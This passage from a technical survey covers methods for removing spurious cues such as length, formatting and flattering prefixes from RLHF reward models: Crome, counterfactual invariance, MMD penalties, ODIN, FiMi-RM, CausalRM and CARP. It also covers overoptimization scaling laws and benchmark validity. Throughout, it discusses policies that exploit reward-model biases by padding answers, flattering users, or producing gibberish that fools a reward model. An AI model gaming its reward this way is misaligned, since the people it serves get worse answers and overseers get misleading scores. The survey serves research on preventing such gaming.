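where $q$ is quality, $s$ is the amount of the cue and $a$ is a constant large enough to keep on-topic rewards positive. All off-topic answers score zero, so every tie is satisfied, and on-topic answers always beat off-topic ones. The new comparisons therefore fit perfectly for any $b$, including one that pays a large bonus for bullet points whenever the answer is relevant. The Crome paper even describes something close to this as the intended lesson: the model should reward bullet points only when the content is relevant.

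The researchers compared ties with irrelevant prompts to two alternatives that keep the prompt relevant. *Paraphrase ties* pair an answer with a reworded copy. For *aligned ties*, a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping its own style. The table gives each version's lead over RRM in percentage points, for pairwise Gemma-2-9B models:

| Ties added to the quality rewrites | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
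|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant prompt | +5.4 | +0.7 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Half irrelevant, half aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

Paraphrase and aligned ties slightly lower the RewardBench average, and ties with irrelevant prompts lower the reWordBench average by 1.1 points. These results contradict the paper's claim that every kind of tie is better than none.

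Chat Hard accounts for the entire RewardBench gain from irrelevant prompts. A model that doesn't reward off-topic answers for their style should do well on pairs where a polished answer addresses the wrong question and a plainer one addresses the right question. It won't necessarily do better on reWordBench, where the answers mostly remain relevant. Aligned ties, which a model can't satisfy just by detecting irrelevance, helped most there. The formula above would predict this pattern, although differences of about a point could be noise.

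Aligned ties have a drawback too, as the lead on Reasoning fell from 7.0 points without ties to 4.5 with them. The researchers found that the rewritten answers didn't perfectly match the content of the preferred ones. If a rewrite leaves a mistake in a solution, the reward model learns from the tie that the mistake doesn't matter. Mixing both kinds of tie recovered much of the benefit of each, and is a reasonable default for a developer who has the resources to rewrite answers.

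### What the listing model counts as quality

Crome needs a correct list of quality attributes, though it doesn't need a list of cues. When the researchers replaced the attributes with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice, RewardBench accuracy fell substantially. Accuracy would also fall, but less, if the listing model sometimes listed a cue as a quality attribute. For the global-warming prompt, it lists "format", which is appropriate because the user asked for a table. For a prompt that doesn't specify a format, the same entry would train the reward model to prefer formatted answers.

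The list can also reintroduce named cues such as length. Worsening "conciseness" creates a pair in which the longer answer loses, the same kind of pair that other developers make to reduce length bias. Improving "completeness" usually makes the winner longer. The net effect on length depends on how often the listing model names each attribute and how heavily it rewrites the answers. In the conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, the length differences between winners and losers cluster more tightly around zero in the rewrites than in the original pairs, so the two effects roughly cancel on this dataset.

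Crome's results also depend on the model that lists the attributes and writes the answers. Using the weaker Gemma-3-27B lowered Crome's RewardBench average from 87.8% to 85.2% and its reWordBench average from 73.1% to 67.9%, and put it below RRM on Chat Hard. Two other language models compared Gemma's and Gemini's lists for 50 prompts and found that 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes matched on average. This suggests the lists are fairly consistent, but Gemma and Gemini could share the same mistaken idea of quality.

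The researchers argue that Crome does more than copy the preferences of the listing model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the trained reward model scores higher than Gemini on RewardBench, 87.9% to 85.0%. This is good evidence that Gemini's rewrites are more useful than its direct judgments. When Gemini rewrites an answer to make it worse, the label follows from the rewrite, so it can be correct even if Gemini would have struggled to judge the two answers blind. But Gemini still determines what counts as better or worse. On Safety, where Crome gained most, its score of 87.0% is close to Gemini's 86.3%.

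To teach a reward model to ignore agreement with the user, the rewrites would need prompts in which the user is wrong and a listing model that puts accuracy first. The conference version reports only a check for flattery and excessive agreement in the rewrites. GPT-4.1 mini rated answers for these traits from 1 to 5, and the rejected answers still scored low after they were improved. The rewrites therefore don't seem to add sycophancy to the training data, but the check doesn't measure whether the reward model still favors an answer that endorses a user's mistake.

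## Training objectives that separate quality from cues

Reweighting, counterfactual pairs and augmentation mainly change the training comparisons. A developer can instead change the loss so that it rises when the reward model's scores depend on the cue. Most such designs need no new answers or labels, but it is difficult to define this dependence in data where nobody has varied the cue by itself.

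### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model *counterfactually invariant* to a cue if its output would have been the same had the cue been different. For a reward model this means

$$r\big(x, y(z)\big) = r\big(x, y(z')\big) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

where $y(z)$ is the answer that would have existed if the cue had taken the value $z$ and everything the cue doesn't influence had stayed the same. A dataset contains only one of these versions of each answer, so nobody can check the equation on ordinary data.

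Invariance can require a reward model to ignore useful content. If a writer aiming for a longer answer would have added a useful example, an invariant reward model must give the answer the same score with or without it. Veitch and colleagues point out that an invariant predictor excludes such information even where it is useful in every setting. This hardly matters for bold text or a stock phrase, but for length it conflicts with the aim of rewarding extra content without rewarding extra words.

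The equation itself cannot be checked, but every invariant model must also satisfy a statistical independence condition that can be tested on ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues prove that the form of this condition depends on how the data arose. When people read answers and then label them, the text causes the label, and an invariant score must be independent of the cue across the whole dataset if nobody has filtered the data. When someone decides that an answer will be good or bad and then writes it, as with RLCD's helpful and unhelpful answers, the label causes the text. An invariant score must then be independent of the cue among answers with the same label, but it need not be independent overall. The same condition applies when the text causes the label and the link between cue and label comes only from how the examples were filtered.

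The example below shows what happens when a developer picks the wrong condition. It uses a perfect score, which is 1 for every good answer and 0 for every bad one, regardless of length. Half of the answers in each row are good. In the first row, a writer produces good and bad answers on request. In the other two, raters who favor long answers approve 90% of good long answers, 60% of good short ones, 40% of bad long ones and 10% of bad short ones.

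| How the data arose | Average score, long / short: all answers | Approved answers only | Rejected answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to order; 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones are long | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Rated by people; length unrelated to quality | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.14 / 0.31 |
| Rated by people; 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones are long | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.10 |

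In the first row, the perfect score meets the within-label condition but not the overall one. Forcing the overall averages to match would take 0.6 off every long answer's score, cutting the margin between a good long answer and a bad short one from 1 to 0.4. In the second row, the overall condition is the right one. Matching the averages within labels would reward length by adding about a sixth of a point to every long answer's score.

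The third row is the closest to real preference data, and there the perfect score fails both conditions. Enforcing the overall condition penalizes length by 0.6 points, and enforcing the within-label condition penalizes it by 0.3. Veitch and colleagues' theory assumes that the part of the text the cue doesn't affect is also statistically independent of the cue. They acknowledge that when this assumption fails, the method discards more information than it needs to.

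Veitch and colleagues' experiments support the distinction where the assumption holds. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, where the label comes first because reviewers write to explain a rating. They planted a cue by altering the words "the" and "a". When they switched the cue in test reviews, the predicted label changed in 1.4% of cases after training with the condition within labels. With the overall condition, that rate was never below 2.8%, and accuracy fell. In another test where the label came first, with sentiment as the cue, the overall condition made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

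A reward model can satisfy the right condition and still not be invariant. For example, a model might add a point to long answers on half of the prompts and subtract a point from them on the other half. Long and short answers could then have the same distribution of scores, even though every answer's score would change with its length.

### Penalizing differences between score distributions

To train with such a condition, a developer needs a number for how far the scores of two groups differ. Veitch and colleagues use *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It takes the function, from a chosen class, whose average differs most between the groups, and reports that difference. With a kernel $k(a,b)$ that measures how similar two scores are, the squared value is

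$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ come from one group and $b$ and $b'$ from the other. It is the average similarity within the groups minus the average similarity between them. With $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ and two answers per group, it gives:

| Scores of short answers | Scores of long answers | Difference in means | Squared MMD |
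|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0.35 |

The last row shows the advantage over comparing averages, because the groups have the same mean but different spreads.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, bring this penalty to reward models. They sort answers into $M$ bins by the value of the cue, such as ranges of length, and minimize

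$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\text{margin})\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}),$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The developer has to know the cue and measure it for every answer. Wang and colleagues derive the overall version from a graph in which raters respond directly to the cue. They also test a *conditional* version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

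For length, they trained reward models on the Alpaca preference data from Llama-3 8B, then sampled 50 answers per prompt and ranked them by reward. Models trained with a larger $\lambda$ ranked shorter answers higher. Their preference for length therefore changed, but a model that had started to penalize length would produce the same pattern.

Their sycophancy test adds "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. Because the phrase is added after the responses are labeled, Veitch and colleagues' theorem favors the conditional version. Policies trained with that version were indeed less sycophantic than those trained with the overall version.

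The penalty has a weakness that neither paper discusses. It compares scores across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when all of a prompt's scores shift by the same amount. Suppose one prompt asks for an essay and has answers of 300 and 400 words, and another asks for a capital city and has answers of 5 and 20 words. In each pair, the longer answer scores 1 and the shorter scores 0. With a bin boundary at 100 words, both bins contain the scores 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero even though the model always scores the longer answer higher. Fein and colleagues found the same problem with pooled correlations. Centering scores within each prompt and binning answers by their length relative to the other answer would avoid it.

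### Subtracting a length score: ODIN and FiMi-RM

ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two linear output heads. Training fits the sum of their scores to the preference labels, while pushing one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to. The developer then discards the length head and uses the other as the reward. The only information this requires about the cue is each answer's length. However, ODIN uses the Pearson correlation, which measures only linear relationships. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words scored 0, 1 and 0, the correlation would be zero even though length determined the score.

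Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, drop the assumption of a straight line. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. It first trains an ordinary reward model, bias included. It then trains a small network that receives only the length of an answer and outputs a prediction $\hat r$, adjusted to correlate as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage the reward model minimizes

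$$-\log\sigma(\text{margin}) + \big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|,$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a batch. The two networks take turns every eight steps, so the small one keeps finding whatever length pattern remains. The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. A fixed penalty per word would therefore be too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones.

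Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs of human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and split the test set by which answer was longer:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: all / preferred longer / rejected longer | Gemma2-9B: all / preferred longer / rejected longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% / 80.7% / 56.9% | 66.4% / 80.9% / 47.6% |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5% / 79.8% / 59.0% | 67.3% / 79.4% / 51.8% |
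| ODIN | 70.1% / 78.6% / 59.5% | 67.8% / 76.8% / 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% / 73.6% / 65.7% | 67.3% / 69.1% / 66.4% |

FiMi-RM cut the gap between the two halves from 24 points to 8 on Qwen and from 33 to 3 on Gemma, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Zhao and colleagues take the narrower gap as evidence of less bias.

It could also mean that the method overcorrected for length. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the longer answer is better two-thirds of the time, and raters, who ignore length, pick the better answer 80% of the time. The longer answer wins 600 pairs (60%), close to the 58% in this test set. A perfect judge of quality would agree with the label in 533 of those 600 pairs (89%) but in only 267 of the other 400 (67%), because the shorter winners include more of the raters' mistakes. The perfect judge therefore has a gap of 22 points, nearly the same as the ordinary Qwen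 model's. Zhao and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, noting that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

### Splitting the representation: CausalRM

The designs above all require a named cue. CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, does not. It maps the model's internal representation $h$ of an answer to two random vectors, a causal part $z^c$ with 128 dimensions and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$ with 512. A linear head computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. The loss is

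$$L_{\text{pref}}(z^c) + \lambda_1 \text{KL}(z^c) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \text{KL}(z^{nc}) - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}(z^{nc}).$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can carry. $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how badly a decoder rebuilds $h$ from both parts together, so that training can't simply discard information. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second head, the adversary, which learns to predict the preferred answer from $z^{nc}$ while the encoder learns to make it fail.

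To test robustness, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data. They also trained the starting model on text with this prefix. In the test data, they added the prefix to preferred and rejected answers with the same probability, 0.3, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. Training on the prefixed data instead of clean data lowered the standard reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2% and CausalRM's from 72.3% to 70.6%.

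They also compared it with methods that received the cue explicitly, and with InfoRM, which limits the information in a single representation without splitting it. "New" datasets in this table come from different sources than the training data:

| Reward model | Knows the cue | Math: familiar / new datasets | Prefix test: familiar / new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 67.9% / 83.0% | 59.2% / 53.9% |
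| InfoRM | No | 66.1% / 82.5% | 66.8% / 57.3% |
| ODIN | Yes | 68.8% / 83.2% | 66.7% / 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | Yes | 69.3% / 83.6% | 67.1% / 57.9% |
| CausalRM | No | 70.1% / 85.6% | 70.6% / 61.2% |

The prefix that Yang and colleagues call sycophantic is a fixed string that doesn't agree with anything. The test shows that CausalRM resists a stock phrase, but not whether it rewards an answer that endorses a user's mistake.

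The math tests are more informative. Yang and colleagues measured length sensitivity only on correct solutions, which holds correctness fixed. The standard deviation of the average score across length groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. They also replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one, leaving the rest unchanged. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. CausalRM's scores therefore do respond to correctness, so its low sensitivity to length isn't due to a general lack of sensitivity.

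The reason the method works is harder to explain. A cue that predicts the label in training, such as the prefix, lowers $L_{\text{pref}}$ if it enters the causal part, $z^c$. If it enters the non-causal part, $z^{nc}$, the adversary can use it, and the loss goes up. Both terms therefore push the cue towards $z^c$, when it belongs in $z^{nc}$. The information limit on $z^c$ might keep the cue out, but removing that limit lowered accuracy on the familiar prefix test by only 0.5 points. Removing the limit on $z^{nc}$ lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, removing the adversary lowered it by 3.3, and removing both limits brought it down to 46.0%, below chance. The parts evidently work together in a way that the causal explanation doesn't describe.

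### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a faithful answer contains enough information to reconstruct its prompt, while padding and flattery don't help. Their method, CARP, first collects four answers to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from other language models. A linear decoder learns to predict a numerical representation $x$ of the prompt from sparse features $u$ of each answer. Whatever the four answers share tends to reflect the prompt, and individual quirks tend to average out. The score is the squared error

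$$s(u,x) = \big\|\hat L u + \hat b - x\big\|^2,$$

so a lower value means a closer match. Reward-model training then minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

with $w$ for the preferred answer and $l$ for the rejected one. At the exact minimum, the new reward equals the ordinary one minus $k$ times the error, so answers that match their prompt closely get a bonus.

In practice, $k$ is so large that the loss probably works differently. It is 64,000 for the 9-billion-parameter model. Differences in $s$ are often a few thousandths, since only about 7% of pairs exceed 0.005, the cutoff above which Lu and colleagues switch the term off. A difference of 0.002 shifts the margin by 128, far more than a reward model's usual margins. Pairs have almost no effect on training when the preferred answer matches the prompt less well than the rejected one by an amount within the cutoff,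 while pairs where it matches better count in full. This is close to reweighting with weights of 0 and 1. Training an ordinary model on the selected pairs alone would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

The decoder gave the original answer a better score than a longer or more sycophantic GPT-4o-mini rewrite in 87.7% of 300 tests. It gave the preferred answer a better score than the rejected one 48.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the score adds something human labels lack. It also means the score is little help in choosing the better of two relevant answers. A confident wrong answer can match its prompt as well as a correct one, and an answer that restates the question might match even better.

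| RewardBench category, 9B models | Ordinary | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Weighted average | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

Safety performance fell because refusals don't match harmful requests, so the method has a cutoff. With a 2B model, CARP raised the weighted average from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%.

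In a further test, Lu and colleagues rewrote answers twice, as in RATE, to compare a longer version with a shorter one. A reward model that ignored length would score each version higher half the time. CARP's rate was 48.0%, compared with 24.6% for the ordinary model. CARP also scored an on-topic long answer above one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

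Like RRM's causal graph, CARP leaves out cues that depend on the prompt, such as agreement with the user. CARP's score could easily favor agreement, because an answer that repeats the user's opinion makes the prompt easier to recover.

### What observed comparisons can't determine

Each of these designs relies on an assumption that we can't verify from the comparisons. In the two-feature example, the raters who produced the data put a weight of 0.53 on quality ($c$) and 0.24 on length ($s$). They may be biased towards length, in which case the right reward is $0.53\,c$. Or length may stand for a thoroughness that users need and the quality feature misses, in which case the right reward is $0.53\,c + 0.24\,s$. Both explanations give the same probability for every label, so we can't tell which is right from any loss computed from those labels.

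Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, treat a text as the product of hidden factors, some spurious and some not. They note that these factors generally cannot be recovered from data without further assumptions, and set out what extra information would be enough.

Their first theorem assumes that the developer can measure the cue. If the spurious factors vary enough with the cue, and the model matches the distribution of the data, then training can recover the other factors as a block, up to an invertible transformation. Two values of the cue are sufficient. But the theorem defines the good factors as those independent of the cue. If the cue is length, a method that follows the theorem would therefore discard some quality along with the padding, as length balancing does.

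Ng and colleagues tested a method based on this theorem with small models built on BERT and GPT-2. In one experiment, the cue was the phrase "Yes, you are right.", which appeared with correct answers more often in training than in testing. In the worst test condition, their method scored 63%, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model. When the cue was whether a shoe review mentioned color or size, the corresponding scores were 60%, 34% and 31%.

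The second theorem covers the case where nobody has measured the cue. It assumes several labelers, each of whom responds to some of the factors. If the first responds to factors 1 to 4 and the second to factors 3 to 5, training can recover the factors they share, 3 and 4, under certain technical conditions. The shared factors are the right ones only if every labeler responds to all the good factors and no spurious factor influences everyone. Ng and colleagues note that a spurious factor that all labelers use "would be indistinguishable from a true causal one". This condition often fails, because some cues appeal to most raters, and in UltraFeedback a single model, GPT-4, supplied all the ratings. Ng and colleagues ran no experiments on this version.

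CausalRM has a similar theorem. The theorem assumes several environments in which the cues vary while the reward stays fixed, and a causal part whose distribution is the same in all of them. The training loss has no term for environments, so training does not enforce that assumption.

Requiring the reward to be simple doesn't get around the limit either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward as a sum of non-negative factors, with priors that keep most of them near zero. This can suppress features that contribute little to predicting the labels, but a strong cue contributes a lot, so it can remain in the reward.

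### What each method requires

Data-side methods face the same limit, but they add information to the comparisons, such as pairs labeled as ties because one response is longer but no better. An objective that uses only the original comparisons has to assume that extra words don't make a response better.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Added cost | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
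| Length balancing | Length of each answer | Almost none | Longer answers are no better on average |
| Patterning | A benchmark that separates cue from quality | About 2,000 GPU-hours, then a training run per target | The benchmark's averages hide no important group of prompts |
| Counterfactual pairs | A named cue and a rewriting model | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of rewrites | The rewrite keeps quality as labeled |
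| Ties | Pairs of equal quality | Careful checks on a few hundred pairs or more | The person or model checking them ignores the cue |
| RRM | Nothing about the cue | Over three times the training data | Cues don't depend on the prompt |
| Crome | A language model that lists quality attributes | About ten rewrites per pair | The list contains no cues |
| MMD penalty | The cue's value for each answer, and how the labels arose | One extra loss term | Quality is independent of the cue, overall or within labels |
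| ODIN, FiMi-RM | Length of each answer | An extra head or a small network | Quality is uncorrelated with length |
| CausalRM | Nothing about the cue | 6.5 hours of training instead of 6.2 | Cues end up in the non-causal part |
| CARP | Nothing about the cue | 60,000 generated answers and under an hour to train the decoder | Cues don't depend on the prompt |

The new objectives mostly require fewer resources than obtaining new data, though not fewer than training-free repairs such as SteerRM. The MMD penalty is attractive for a stock phrase or formatting habit unrelated to quality, because its assumption is reasonable there and it requires few resources. Length and agreement with the user do correlate with quality, so the assumption is probably false for them.

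A developer with reliable rewrites can also combine the two approaches by penalizing the difference in score between an answer and its rewrite. Veitch and colleagues point out that this enforces counterfactual invariance directly, so the developer doesn't have to know how the labels were produced.

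## Testing the policy, and why reward-model benchmarks are not enough

Most of the results so far come from fixed pairs of answers, chosen before any policy was trained on the reward. An error that affects one answer in a hundred hardly changes accuracy on fixed pairs, but if it raises the reward for those answers, training will make the policy produce more of them.

### How a small cue weight matters more as N grows

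Suppose a correction has cut a reward model's weight on length to 0.1 per unit, compared with 1 per unit of quality. Most of the policy's answers to a prompt are about equally long, but one in 100 is 30 units longer, which adds 3 to its reward. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the long answers are no better or worse on average than the others.

On random pairs of these answers, the reward model picks the better one 99% of the time. Best-of-N gives very different results:

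| N | Quality of chosen answer, no length weight | Quality of chosen answer, length weight 0.1 | Its reward | Chosen answers that ramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 13% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.63 | 3.09 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.63 | 4.52 | 96% |

Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 raises the reward by 1.4 but does not change quality. If the extra words reduce the answer's value to the reader by one unit, the chosen answer's value falls from 1.45 at N = 16 to 0.67 at N = 1,000.

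The damage comes from rare, extreme answers. If length followed a normal distribution and were independent of quality, a weight of 0.1 on length would reduce the quality gain by about 0.5% at every N. Best-of-N can also select only from answers the starting model writes. PPO can make rambling answers common and then make them longer, so the length bonus can keep growing until the KL penalty stops it.

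Even the strongest reward models make errors of this kind. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to find nonsense text that the model scored above reference answers from GPT-5. Random strings scored far lower, so a fixed test set would be unlikely to contain text that fools the model.

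### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how quality changes as optimization continues. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people. They labeled pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

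They measured drift from the starting model by the KL divergence, the same quantity that PPO's penalty uses. For best-of-N it is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. With $d$ for its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimization reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

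Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer indicates quality. If they are right, a remedy for spurious cues should mostly lower $\beta$, and accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't measure $\beta$.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A penalty can limit the damage from a biased reward, but this experiment gives no evidence that it can replace a better reward.

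This method can miss length bias because the gold model is itself a learned reward model. If it favors long answers as the proxy does, its score will keep rising as the policy pads its answers.

*Direct alignment* methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model, show a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to win rates judged by GPT-4. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between drift and win rate, but did not reduce overoptimization and may have worsened it.

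In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence. Until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, more optimization helps. Beyond that point, the comparisons no longer contain enough information to support further gains. Quadrupling the data therefore supports only about 1.4 more units of KL.

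To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score. When the labels had no noise, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labeled pairs, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peak scores. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 pairs to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

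Even this slow improvement may be too optimistic for spurious cues, because the labels came from the gold model and not from biased raters. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training policies.

### What benchmark scores predict

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with policy performance. They first had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a policy trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The chosen answers' average score on seven tests, including math, coding and factual recall, had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2.

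They then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, starting from the same policy, which averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. These are five of the results:

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B RL | Tülu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
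| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

RewardBench 2 identified very bad reward models, but its scores hardly predicted PPO results among the decent ones. Nine reward models shared the policy's family and had training prompts like those used for PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the policy scored between 59.5 and 60.7 after training with any of them. Among the 14 reward models that the researchers had not deliberately weakened, the three with the highest best-of-N scores had the three lowest PPO scores. All three were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different branch of the Llama family from the policy's.

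These experiments provide little evidence about spurious cues, because the tests measure ability rather than padding or flattery. Malik and colleagues also report only the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so their results would not show any later decline. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a worse result for the original RewardBench, whose scores correlated negatively with policy performance among the top reward models.

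One possible reason for the gap between best-of-N and PPO is that best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, while PPO also uses the differences between their scores. Suppose a policy writes answers A and B equally often and almost never writes C. One reward model scores them 0, 0.9 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.01 and 1. Both rank the answers correctly and cover the same range, but at the start of training the first pushes the policy from A towards B 90 times as strongly.

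Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the answers the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. The variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model may train one policy quickly and another slowly. This would fit the PPO results for the Llama-based reward models, although Malik and colleagues did not measure variance.

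In the main experiment, the reward model ArmoRM defined the true reward, and the policy was Pythia-2.8B. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of pairs written by the policy itself and pairs from UltraFeedback. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, Razin and colleagues measured:

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
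|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is due in large part to the compressed model, which the researchers built as an extreme case.

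Accuracy still mattered later in training, because policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner and could get worse. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting model.

Removing a cue from a reward model also removes the variation in scores that came from the cue, which complicates any test of the debiased model. In the two-feature example, reducing the length weight from 0.24 to zero lowers the mean squared margin from 0.41 to 0.36. The drop would be much larger on a prompt where the answers differ mostly in length. After the same number of training steps, a policy trained on the debiased model could therefore pad its answers less simply because it had learned less.

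### Substitution and overcorrection

If a reward model is corrected for its reliance on one cue, the policy can still exploit others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) names this problem and describes correcting a single bias as redirecting optimization pressure.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a direct test. Its method finds exploits during policy training and adds a penalty for each. The researchers used the resulting answers to build new preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model, while the rejected answer to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. The reward model retrained on these pairs was about as accurate as the original on the test set, but a policy could still exploit it, mostly in different ways.

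The method for choosing the preferred answers may have contributed to this, because requiring a high score from the original reward model passes on any other biases that model has. A fairer test of retraining would have people or a separate judge choose the preferred answers.

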